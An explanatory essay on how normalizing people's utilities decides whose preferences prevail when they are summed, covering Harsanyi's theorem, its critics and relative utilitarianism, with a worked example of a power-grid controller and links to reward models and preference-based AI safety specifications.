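# Putting people's preferences on a common scale: how utility normalization decides whose preferences prevail in AI rules

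## Why adding up preferences needs a common scale

Utility normalization puts different people's preferences on one numerical scale so that adding the numbers makes sense. It comes from welfare economics and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's rankings into one collective ranking. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers often give an AI system a rule or training target that combines many people's preferences, usually by adding them.

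Preferences do not come with a common scale for adding them up. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged actions by the sum of everyone's happiness, had doubts about adding happiness up. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) opens with one of them: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

Suppose an AI controller runs a city's power grid and needs a rule for shortages. Rule A cuts off businesses first, and rule B cuts off homes first. Rule C is close to B but guarantees every home a little power in the evening. Two equally large groups, residents and businesses, score the three rules from 0 to 100. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same scores.

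| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Businesses | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 105 |

Rule C has the highest sum, by five points. Whether those five points mean anything depends on what a point is.

### What a utility number means

Economists call such a set of scores a utility function. It gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers more. If the scores only need to record a ranking, the spacing between them is arbitrary. Residents, who prefer A to C and C to B, could just as well score A at 100, C at 99 and B at 0.

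In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to give the spacing a meaning. They looked at choices between lotteries, which are gambles over the options, such as a 30% chance of rule A and a 70% chance of rule B. They put four conditions on a person's choices. The person can compare any two lotteries. The comparisons never run in a circle. No outcome is so extreme that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers. If a person meets these conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. These numbers are called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

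*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes a way to find these numbers by asking people which gamble between their best and worst options is exactly as good as the option being scored. For example, residents could be asked to compare rule C for certain with a gamble that yields A with some probability and B otherwise. If they are indifferent when the chance of A is 15%, then C scores 15 for them on a scale from 0 to 100. Businesses are indifferent between C and a gamble that yields B with 90% probability and A otherwise, so C scores 90 for them.

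The gaps between scores now correspond to choices a person would make. For residents, going from C to A adds 85 points, while going from B to C adds only 15. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that comparing gaps like these is equivalent to choosing between gambles. Here, it means that residents would rather toss a coin between A and B than have C for certain.

However, whoever writes the numbers down can still choose the size of the unit and the position of zero. If u describes a person, then so does a·u + b, where a sets the unit and can be any number above 0, and b sets the zero and can be any number. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so whichever lottery scored higher before still scores higher. For example, doubling the businesses' scores and adding 40 puts rules A, B and C at 40, 240 and 220. C is still nine-tenths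 of the way from worst to best, and no business would choose differently in any gamble. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Each person's choices fix only the ratio of one gap to another within that person's own scores.

Each person's utilities are therefore measured on a separate scale with its own unit. As a result, Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the sum of utilities across a population "is not even well-defined" when they come from a separate ranking for each individual.

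### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities anyway comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries and the collective ranking all meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. He also required the collective ranking to respect unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. In its strong form, if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, the collective ranking must too, and if at least one of them strictly prefers p, p must rank strictly higher.

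These demands look mild, and they leave only one possible form for the collective ranking. Write v₁ to vₙ for the utility functions of n people and v₀ for the collective one. Then, in the version that Karni and Weymark state, for every lottery p

v₀(p) = w₁·v₁(p) + w₂·v₂(p) + … + wₙ·vₙ(p) + c

where every weight w is a positive number and c is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. A rational ranking that respects unanimity is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

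If two lotteries give each person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the collective ranking must be indifferent too. Collective utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities. Each person's utility for a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is the average of their utilities for the two. The same is true of collective utility, because it also obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. A function that turns averages into averages in this way has to be linear, and the strict part of the Pareto principle makes the weights positive. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker assumption, requiring only that the collective ranking be indifferent whenever everyone is. The formula still holds under this assumption, but the weights can be zero or negative.

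On the grid, residents and businesses rank the three rules in exactly opposite orders, so the Pareto principle does not apply to any pair of them. It does apply to some gambles. A 12.5% chance of A with an 87.5% chance of B is worth 12.5 to residents and 87.5 to businesses. Both groups prefer C, which is worth 15 to residents and 90 to businesses, so every acceptable ranking puts C above that gamble. Unanimity does not determine whether C should also rank above A or above B.

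Some philosophers and economists reject the conditions. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are, in which case Harsanyi's sum would not measure their total well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection but concedes that the theorem supports at most a *weighted* sum.

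Weighted sums of preferences arise in AI in at least two places. When developers train a model on human feedback, they collect many people's judgments of its outputs and fit a single score to them, usually through a reward model, which is trained on those judgments to score new outputs. The score blends the raters' preferences even if nobody specified weights. Researchers have also proposed deriving a safety specification, a formal statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about, from the preferences of the people the system affects. This idea is relevant to the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research agency. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to merging several objectives into one for a learning system, and notes that the same weights must then hold in every situation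 the system meets. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, discusses the theorem in relation to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. The essay recommends finding "some way" of putting everyone's utilities on one scale and summing the results. It argues that any other method can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone.

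### Changing a unit is changing a weight

Harsanyi's proof does not determine how to weight people's utilities. It starts from a collective ranking and shows that if the ranking meets certain conditions, some set of weights reproduces it. The designer of a grid controller starts with the individual utilities and wants the ranking, so she has to choose the weights herself. Peitler and Schlag (2024) write in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi "does not identify the weights", and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) likewise describes them as open to arbitrary choice.

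In the grid, any of the three rules can win, depending on the weights. If residents have a weight of 1 and businesses a weight of k, the totals are 100 for A, 100k for B, and 15 + 90k for C. Rule A wins when k is below about 0.94, rule C when k is between 0.94 and 1.5, and rule B when k is above 1.5. Each of these outcomes satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. Rule C wins in the original table, where k is 1, but cutting the businesses' weight by about 6% would make A win.

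Changing the businesses' unit instead of the weights means writing their scores on a scale that runs to 50, or to 200, while everyone's opinions stay the same.

| Businesses' scores for A, B, C | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 45 (unit halved) | 100 | 50 | 60 | A |
| 0, 100, 90 (as reported) | 100 | 100 | 105 | C |
| 0, 200, 180 (unit doubled) | 100 | 200 | 195 | B |

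Businesses have the same preferences in all three rows. In each, they are indifferent between C and a 90% chance of B, so they could accurately describe themselves with any of the rows. But each row leads to a different rule for the city.

The algebra takes one line. If a person has weight w and someone replaces that person's utility u by a·u + b, the contribution to the sum becomes

w·(a·u + b) = (w·a)·u + w·b

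The last term is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the ranking. The remaining term is the old utility with the weight multiplied by a. Doubling a person's unit is therefore the same operation as doubling that person's weight, and we could not distinguish the two by observing the person's choices.

Karni and Weymark read the ratio of two people's weights as an exchange rate for converting one person's gain into the other's. But the rate depends on which utility functions represent the two people, much as the rate for converting a price into yen depends on whether the price is in euros or cents. They add that if the utilities are in different units, each weight needs its own unit to cancel the difference.

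Giving everyone a weight of 1 rules nothing out until someone has fixed the units of utility. Every row of the table above already has equal weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee an equal weight on each utility function, and could not do so without first giving the scale of the utilities a meaning. Greaves adds that one can always write the result as an unweighted sum by picking a suitable utility function for each person.

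Harsanyi thought that weighting people equally needed no extra moral assumption. The essay *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* quotes his reason, which comes from a different argument. He argued that someone judging impartially should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and would then maximize the average of everybody's utility. Equal chances give each person an equal share in the average, but the average also assumes that a point of utility is the same size for a resident as for a business, which equal chances do not ensure.

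Lengths are comparable because two people can hold the same ruler against different objects. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in their 1957 textbook on game theory that utility has no such "outside thing". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) sets out to supply one, which would give utility a natural common unit. For preferences over lotteries, one way to do this without referring to anyone's private scale is to choose a shift in probabilities that everyone welcomes and define its benefit as one unit for each person.

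Many such shifts exist, and they can put different rules first. On the grid, suppose a gamble between A and B is replaced with rule C for certain. If the gamble gave A a 12.5% chance, residents and businesses each gain 2.5 of their reported points. Counting both gains as one unit makes a resident's point worth the same as a business's, and C has the highest sum. If the gamble gave A a 14% chance, residents gain 1 point and businesses gain 4, so a resident's point is worth four of a business's and A has the highest sum. If it gave A an 11% chance, residents gain 4 points and businesses gain 1, so a business's point is worth four of a resident's and B has the highest sum. Both groups welcome all three shifts, so each is a legitimate common unit by this test. Caradonna and Raines argue that Harsanyi's weights are left open because so many units are admissible, and that choosing among them takes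 further economic or moral considerations.

### Comparing gains and comparing levels

When preferences are added up, the zero point of each person's scale doesn't affect how the options rank, but it can when preferences are combined in other ways.

Harsanyi separates two claims that people easily confuse: that Ann would gain more than Ben from a spare concert ticket, and that Ann is better off than Ben. Comparing gains requires a common unit, while comparing levels requires the two scales to match at particular points, so that the same number means the same degree of well-being. Adding utilities requires comparing only gains. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle requires comparing levels, because it ranks arrangements by how well off the worst-off person is.

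Adding 100 to each of the residents' scores in the grid changes which option maximin selects, but not which has the highest sum. The shift moves the residents' zero but doesn't change their unit. They now give A 200, B 100 and C 115. The sums are 200, 200 and 205, so C still leads by five points. On the scores as reported, the worse-off group has 0 under A, 0 under B and 15 under C, so maximin selects C. After the shift, the worse-off group has 0 under A, 100 under B and 90 under C, so maximin selects B.

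Harsanyi points out that, for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, anyone who accepts comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains. Suppose a resident under rule B is exactly as well off as a business under rule A, and a resident under rule A is exactly as well off as a business under rule B. Then the resident gains as much from moving from B to A as the business gains from moving from A to B. That match fixes the ratio for converting between their utility scales, so all their other gains and losses can be compared too. Comparing gains alone doesn't establish who is better off, since two people can gain the same amount while one remains far worse off than the other throughout.

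The choice of zero point makes no difference as long as the same people are affected under every option. If one policy leads to a larger population than another, adding a constant to everyone's utility raises the two sums by different amounts, so the choice of zero can change which policy has the higher total. A rule for power cuts doesn't raise this problem. To choose between A, B and C by adding utilities, the city needs only one number, which is a business's gain from moving from its worst rule to its best, divided by the corresponding gain for a resident. Economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about whether that number can be discovered or has to be decided.

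## Whether comparing people's gains is a matter of fact or judgment

The British economist Lionel Robbins started the modern dispute in 1932. He argued that a person can compare her own satisfactions by introspection, but that nobody can observe two people's satisfactions and measure one against the other. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons had made a similar point. If one person felt every pleasure and pain a thousand times more intensely than another, nobody would ever find out, he wrote, because the two would make the same choices.

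Robbins argued that science contains only claims that observation can test. Observation reveals choices, and each choice shows how one person weighs things against each other. "Ann gains more than Ben" is therefore not a scientific claim, but this doesn't show that nobody should ever make it. Economists of the Austrian school did want to ban such comparisons from welfare economics, but Mises Wire, a publication sympathetic to that school, points out that Robbins never called them meaningless. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938) he described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". He held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration", a view Karni and Weymark quote with approval. On this view the city can still use a common scale for residents and businesses, provided it admits that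 the scale is an ethical assumption.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951 and wrote that comparing utilities across people "has no meaning". He then looked for a method of forming a collective ranking without such comparisons. He wanted it to work for any combination of preferences, rank x above y when everyone prefers x to y, rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options, and give no single person the power to decide everything. Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and the only inputs are people's rankings.

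Replacing rankings with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's result, because they add only the ratios of gaps within each person's own scale. List (2002) explains in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that the result no longer holds if we can compare either gains or levels of utility between people. The best argument against Arrow's refusal to make such comparisons is that a planner who refuses has to give up one of four conditions that most people would want to keep. Arrow later softened his position. In an interview that Caradonna and Raines quote, he said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

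### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi thought that different people's gains could be added together. He argued that people compare each other's gains all the time by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. A shop owner can ask whether she would rather be herself with a closed shop or a pensioner who dislikes the cold and has no evening heating. If everyone who knew enough about both lives gave the same answer, the comparison would look like a fact.

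Harsanyi expected agreement because he thought the same psychological laws govern everyone. A person's tastes depend on causes such as upbringing and biology, so anyone who understood those causes could work out what each person would want. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what causes a preference with what is preferred. Upbringing may cause one man to love opera and another to love football. Two observers who know this can predict both men's choices perfectly and still disagree about which life they would rather have. Broome concludes that comparisons of well-being need a different basis.

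Harsanyi's second argument is stronger. He wrote that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, assuming a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". This is ordinary scientific parsimony, and it answers Jevons. We can't rule out that someone who behaves like everyone else feels everything a thousand times more strongly, but we have no reason to believe it.

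Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, thinks that comparisons of welfare need only justified belief, and that the demand for direct measurement was a mistake. Coakley illustrates this sort of belief with an example in which ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, out of sight. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three that their blue piece is. Someone who knows nothing else should believe that the red string is longer in total. That belief could be wrong, because one student might have cut more than all the others combined. But nobody has evidence of such a student, and giving one student's report extra weight without evidence would be biased.

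In the city's case, half the people affected rank the rules A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Coakley's method cannot separate A from B using rankings alone. More evidence would help only if we knew how to interpret it. List imagines having records of every person's facial expressions, heartbeat and brain activity for every option. Even then, we could multiply one person's utility by ten and assume that her body responds a tenth as strongly to each unit of utility, and every observation would still fit. To rule this out, we have to assume that equally strong feelings produce the same physical signs in everyone.

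I think that assumption is hard to resist for two people who are alike. Parsimony helps much less when people differ, which is when a common scale matters most. Residents and businesses want different things for different reasons, so someone has to decide which similarities between them count. Coakley says the rule against bias could rest on scientific method or on the moral idea that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. The moral version takes us back to Robbins's ethical principle.

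### Comparing roughly

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen argued that comparisons between people's gains can be partial. We may not be able to say exactly how Nero's pleasure in watching Rome burn compares with the Romans' losses, but we can be sure that the losses were larger in total. Sen proposed using a range of exchange rates between people's units of utility and accepting a ranking only if every rate in the range supports it.

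On the grid, rule A won when the business weight k was below about 0.94, B won when it was above 1.5, and C won in between. Suppose everyone agrees that k lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Rule C beats B across the whole range, so the city can drop B. Rule A beats C at the bottom of the range but loses to it higher up, so those two stay unranked. If the city could agree on a range from 1 to 1.2, C would beat both other rules.

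The ends of the range are comparisons too, and somebody has to pick them. Moving the lower end from 1 to 0.9 brings rule A back into contention. But a rough comparison needs much less agreement than an exact one. It also lets people see which disagreements matter, so nobody on the grid has to argue about whether k is 1.1 or 1.2.

### Hausman's dilemma

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that preferences do supply a common scale, and that the scale is a bad one. His argument, as Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, lays it out, has three premises:

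1. If well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences, the only way to compare people is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's worst option a 0 and everyone's best option a 1.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable.

Together they imply that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences.

The first premise needs the most argument. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that Hausman has called accurate, explains the reasoning. If a utility number records only how high the world ranks in a person's preferences, then someone at the bottom of her ranking has none of her preferences satisfied, and neither does anyone else at the bottom of theirs. Saying that one of them is lower would require some other quantity, such as misery, which the theory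 has ruled out. The same reasoning applies to people at the top of their rankings. If the scale between the two has meaningful spacing and is bounded at both ends, everyone's position on it is a fraction between 0 and 1. With rankings alone, or with a scale that has no top or bottom, Hausman thinks positions in between can't be compared.

This differs from the usual case for the zero-one rule, which appeals to fairness. It also uses a different scale from the one on the grid. Hausman's 0 and 1 are the worst and best things a person has ever conceived of, whatever options the city is considering. If the gap between rules A and B covers 2% of that range for a resident and 1% for a business owner, the business owner's gain counts half as much as the resident's, so k is 0.5 and rule A wins.

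The results can be strange. A person who can imagine great bliss counts as worse off than her neighbour because her actual life falls further short of the best life she can imagine. Hausman accepts that this follows and blames the preference theory for it.

Critics have mostly attacked the first premise. Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments for it fail. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, say the premise is clearly false, because a common scale can use other statistics, such as the variance of each person's utilities. I doubt this alone answers Hausman, who could accept that other scales exist and still deny that they measure how fully a preference is satisfied. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, takes a more promising approach by separating preferences from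 desires. A preference only ranks one thing above another, but a desire for a single thing can be strong or weak by itself, so two people's desires might be comparable even if their rankings are not. In that case, a designer who has collected only preferences would still lack the information about desires needed to compare people.

### Whether Harsanyi's sum measures welfare

Sen and Weymark object that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are. This objection would apply even if the city had settled the exchange rate between residents and businesses.

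They argue that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are only one of many sets of numbers that fit a person's preferences over gambles. If we give every gamble its expected utility and then square all the numbers, the ranking of gambles stays the same, provided none of the numbers is negative. The only difference is that a gamble's number is no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers.

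Suppose that well-being on the grid is the square of the reported utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Rule C's utilities of 15 for residents and 90 for businesses then become well-being levels of 2.25 and 81. Total well-being is 83.25 under C and 100 under either A or B, so the option with the highest sum of utilities has the lowest sum of well-being. Under this assumption, residents are indifferent between C and a 15% chance of A because they dislike taking risks with their well-being. Their utilities reflect both that caution and how good each outcome is for them.

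A defender of Harsanyi could reply with the same example. A planner who maximizes the expected total of this "real" well-being would choose a gamble with a 12.5% chance of A and an 87.5% chance of B over rule C, because the gamble's expected total is 100. But residents and businesses both prefer C to that gamble, so the planner would be overruling everyone to maximize a quantity that none of them is trying to maximize.

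Greaves goes further and questions whether the rival quantity exists, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" and "happiness" didn't refer to one precise numerical scale. Bentham could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but his usage didn't determine whether it was twice as good. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word exact and showing what followed, not confusing utility with some other quantity called well-being.

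Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique "without further examination", while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. Weymark returned to the subject in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, but he did not think it settled the normative question.

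I find Greaves persuasive on the history, but her argument concerns only the spacing within one person's scale, so it doesn't settle the city's exchange rate between different people's scales.

### A unit defined without anyone's preferences

Caradonna and Raines try to supply that exchange rate without looking into anyone's mind. They start with a case where economists already have a common unit. Suppose people care about two goods, prepaid electricity tokens and hours of guaranteed evening power. Ann's utility is her number of tokens plus 4 times the square root of her hours. Ben's is his number of tokens plus 6 times the square root of his hours. Economists call such utilities quasilinear because the amount of one good, here tokens, is added directly to the total.

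Giving Ann or Ben t more tokens raises that person's utility by exactly t, however much they already have. "Add t tokens" can be defined without reference to anyone's preferences, so tokens can serve as a common unit for measuring gains. If guaranteed power rises from 4 hours to 9, Ann's utility goes up by 4 and Ben's by 6, so Ben gains 1.5 times as much as Ann, measured in tokens.

Caradonna and Raines replace the tokens with any family of changes that behaves in the same way. Write φₜ(x) for the situation x after adding t units of some possibly abstract good. Adding nothing must leave x as it was, and adding t units and then s units must be the same as adding t + s at once. The good is a unit for a person's utility u if

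u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every x and every feasible t. A group's utilities are comparable if a single good meets this condition for all of them.

Under this definition, if Ben had exactly Ann's preferences but his utilities were written as twice hers, the two would have no common unit, because any change that added 1 to her number would add 2 to his. So a planner can't use this method to give extra weight to one of two people with identical preferences. The definition doesn't refute Jevons, because Caradonna and Raines make no claim about what people feel. They ask only whether a planner can consistently treat the numbers as sharing a unit.

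A common unit also requires changes that everyone welcomes. If the grid's only options were rules A and B and gambles between them, every change that helped residents would hurt businesses, so no common unit could exist. Adding rule C, the compromise, makes a common unit possible.

Caradonna and Raines give a general test that uses gradients. A person's gradient lists how fast her utility rises with a small increase in each good. Provided the number of linearly independent gradients is the same in every situation, the utilities are comparable exactly when no weighted sum of the gradients equals zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. With h hours of power, Ann's gradient is (1, 2/√h) and Ben's is (1, 3/√h). The first entry of every such sum is 1, so no sum is zero and their utilities pass the test.

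Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner who has such utilities should add them up if she compares people only by their gains, treats people symmetrically, respects unanimity, and ranks any two options using only everyone's utilities for those two. These conditions are close to Arrow's, except that they allow comparisons of gains.

The problem is that the same preferences can be compared using several common units, which correspond to well-known normalization methods. Suppose a fund will pay Ann and Ben the same amount, either €0, €50 or €100. On a scale where €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1, Ann, who is cautious, gives €50 a utility of 0.8, while Ben gives it 0.3. The fund can either pay each of them €50 for certain or offer a gamble with a 52% chance of paying each €100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.52 for both, so Ann prefers the certain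 payment and Ben prefers the gamble.

| What counts as one unit | Method it produces | Total for €50 | Total for the gamble | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving all the probability from €0 to €100 | Relative utilitarianism | 1.10 | 1.04 | Ann |
| Moving all the probability from €0 to €50 | One of Harsanyi's weighted sums | 2.00 | 2.38 | Ben |
| Raising the chance of every prize above €0 in the same proportion | Nash product | −1.43 | −1.31 | Ben |

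Relative utilitarianism adds people's utilities on the zero-one scale. The Nash product multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms of those gains, as in the last row. In the middle row, the unit is the first €50, which is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben, so Ann's utilities are divided by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.3. Ben's numbers grow much more because he cares so little about the first €50.

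Caradonna and Raines show that these methods, which economists usually present as rivals with separate justifications, all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they use. They also prove that when preferences over gambles are varied enough, the only other ways to add comparable utilities are mixtures of these methods.

But the test still doesn't help Ann and Ben, because every unit in the table passes it. It doesn't show whether a chance of €100 is a better unit than a chance of €50. Adding a €1,000 prize to the list would change even the zero-one unit, which someone could argue is the natural one because it runs from the worst prize to the best.

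Measuring gains in money doesn't settle the matter either. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two taxes, on different goods, that raise the same revenue. One way to compare the taxes is to convert each household's situation into the amount of money that would leave it equally well off at fixed reference prices, then add up the amounts. By this method, taxing the second good is better, with a loss of about 1.31, against 1.55 for taxing the first. But these money values have no common unit. The households do have a common unit if it is defined as an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. Measured that way, taxing the first good is better, with a loss of about 0.65, against 0.88 for taxing the second.

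### Three things a scale can claim

People who use the same scale may be making quite different claims with it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three such claims, using people as their example, although their main interest is in weighing moral theories against each other.

Choosing a scale can be a factual claim about how people's utilities compare. Someone who sets every person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 may believe that the worst option is equally bad for everyone and the best equally good. Evidence could count against this belief. For example, if some residents depend on ventilators at home, it is hard to believe that a power cut is no worse for them than for a shop owner.

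A planner can also use a scale to make a rule fairer. The planner may accept that one person, whom philosophers would call a utility monster, has far stronger preferences than everyone else, and still refuse to let that person dominate. Evidence about the ventilators doesn't refute this use of the scale, because the planner never said that the stakes were equal. A critic would have to argue on moral grounds that a fair rule should give more weight to people who stand to lose more.

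A scale can instead be a convention for reaching agreement when there is no fact to discover. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of range voting, in which everyone scores the candidates between the same two limits. The test of such a convention is whether the people bound by it have reason to accept it.

People can easily switch between these claims mid-argument. A designer might defend equal ranges as fair and then say that rule C "produces the most welfare", a conclusion that only the factual claim would support.

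### When the choice is political, and when it is concealed

A choice of scale is political when more than one scale is defensible, switching between them changes whose preferences prevail, and neither evidence nor logic settles which to use. If any of these conditions fails, the choice is technical. For example, when one option wins on every defensible scale, nobody needs to argue about the scale.

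A choice of scale is concealed when the people it affects can't tell, from what they are shown, that someone made it or that another defensible scale would have produced a different result. A designer can conceal a choice without meaning to. For example, she may report that "all weights were set to 1 and rule C had the highest total" and sincerely believe that she made no choice.

Sen thought the zero-one rule had no special claim to fairness, because other rules are just as symmetrical. He suggested giving each person's worst option a 0 and scaling the rest so that each person's utilities add up to 1. This gives rule A on the grid a total of about 0.87, C about 0.60 and B about 0.53, so A wins instead of C.

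Argument can eliminate some candidates, though. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to Sen's rule because it treats mirror-image sets of scores differently. The residents' scores bunch near the bottom of their scale and the businesses' near the top, and Sen's rule gives residents a bigger unit for that reason alone. I think this is a good objection, but the units that Caradonna and Raines allow can still put any of the three rules first, so the city's choice is political by these definitions.

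One reply is that the charge is empty because every rule needs some convention. List gives the best version of this reply, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no observation of the speaker's behaviour can settle which. Translators choose "rabbit" because it is simpler and fits how they already translate, and nobody considers that choice political. List argues that comparisons of utility can work in the same way. For instance, if we stipulated that moving from deprivation to having plenty is an equal gain for everyone, comparisons of gains would have definite answers.

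This reply is right that a convention needn't be arbitrary and that needing one isn't a defect. The city also can't stay neutral by declining to compare residents with businesses, because requiring unanimity rules out none of the three rules, and whoever picks one makes the comparison anyway. But switching the unit for businesses can change whose power goes off first, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

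Majority voting also depends on a convention that each person gets one vote, regardless of how much they stand to lose. That is a political choice by the definition above, and people have been able to fight over it for centuries because they knew about it. So the reply answers the complaint that a choice was made, but not the complaint that nobody told the people affected.

Karni and Weymark show that the second complaint is easy to avoid. They adopt the zero-one scale, but they explain it clearly enough that a resident who depends on a ventilator could see exactly what to object to. They call it a normative judgment and say that it treats people as equally capable of well-being "even if they do not" have equal capacities. They also warn that adding an option to the list can change how the existing options rank.

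## Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1

The zero-one scale that Karni and Weymark adopt has a simple formula. Take a list of options and one person's utility u for each of them. Her rescaled utility for option x is

s(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

where "lowest" and "highest" mean her lowest and highest utility on the list. Every option between her worst, at 0, and her best, at 1, keeps its relative position. Economists call this range normalization, and relative utilitarianism adds up the rescaled utilities. The formula fails for someone who finds every option equally good, because her range is zero. Peitler and Schlag give such a person 0 for everything, so she has no effect on the result.

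The formula removes the arbitrary unit. If someone replaces u with a·u + b, the subtraction cancels b and the division cancels a. For example, the businesses' doubled and shifted scores of 40, 240 and 220 become 0, 1 and 0.9, just as their original scores do. The totals on the grid are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.05 for C, so C wins whatever units the two groups use.

Dividing by the range also weights preferences. It defines a business's gain from moving from its worst rule to its best as equal to a resident's gain from moving from their own worst rule to their own best, before anyone has learned anything about either group.

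### Where the equal weights come from

Several groups of economists have derived relative utilitarianism from axioms. They keep Harsanyi's weighted sum and add conditions that force the weights to be equal.

Karni and Weymark add only one condition, impartiality. If two people disagree about two options and feel equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent, the collective ranking must treat the options as tied. If the city in the grid had just one resident and one business, switching from B to A would take the resident from 0 to 1 and the business from 1 to 0. The gain and the loss are the same size, so A and B must tie, which requires the two weights to be equal. With equal weights, Rule C wins by 0.05.

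The proof is short because the axiom measures "equally strongly" on the zero-one scale. Someone who thinks the resident has more to lose can agree that equal stakes deserve equal treatment but deny that these stakes are equal. Karni and Weymark recognize that other measures are possible, such as taking the square root of one person's score and the cube of another's, which would change every score except 0 and 1. They give three reasons for using the plain score. It measures strength of preference by a change in the chance of getting one's favourite option, which seems natural. It makes the expected utility of a gamble easy to calculate. And under it, two people with equally strong opposing preferences between two options also have equally strong opposing preferences between gambles over those options. They concede that all three arguments are "contentious".

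In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) imagine watching a planner make choices for many populations with different preferences. Her choices reveal how much probability she would move from one person's favourite option to that person's worst in order to move a small amount from another person's worst option to their favourite. The ratio of these two amounts is the exchange rate between the two people. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always 1, and three axioms, added to the Pareto principle, guarantee this.

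| Axiom | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences | Extra weight for a minority because its preferences differ sharply from everyone else's |
| Invariance | The rate stays the same if people change their minds only about options that they all regard as equivalent to gambles over the other options | Less weight for people whose preferences the planner considers bad taste |
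| Anonymity | The planner treats everyone symmetrically | Extra weight for particular people because of who they are |

Separability makes each person's weight depend only on her own preferences. Invariance then makes that weight a constant, and anonymity makes the constant the same for everyone. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo consider this reasonable because there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens, but a city choosing among three rules has far too few options.

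They also say that whether their axioms are morally plausible is "irrelevant" to their purpose, which is to describe what a planner's choices reveal. A designer who cites the theorem to show that her rule is fair therefore has to defend the axioms herself. Separability would be the hardest axiom to defend to a small group of patients who need power for home dialysis, because it forbids giving them extra weight for having preferences so unlike everyone else's.

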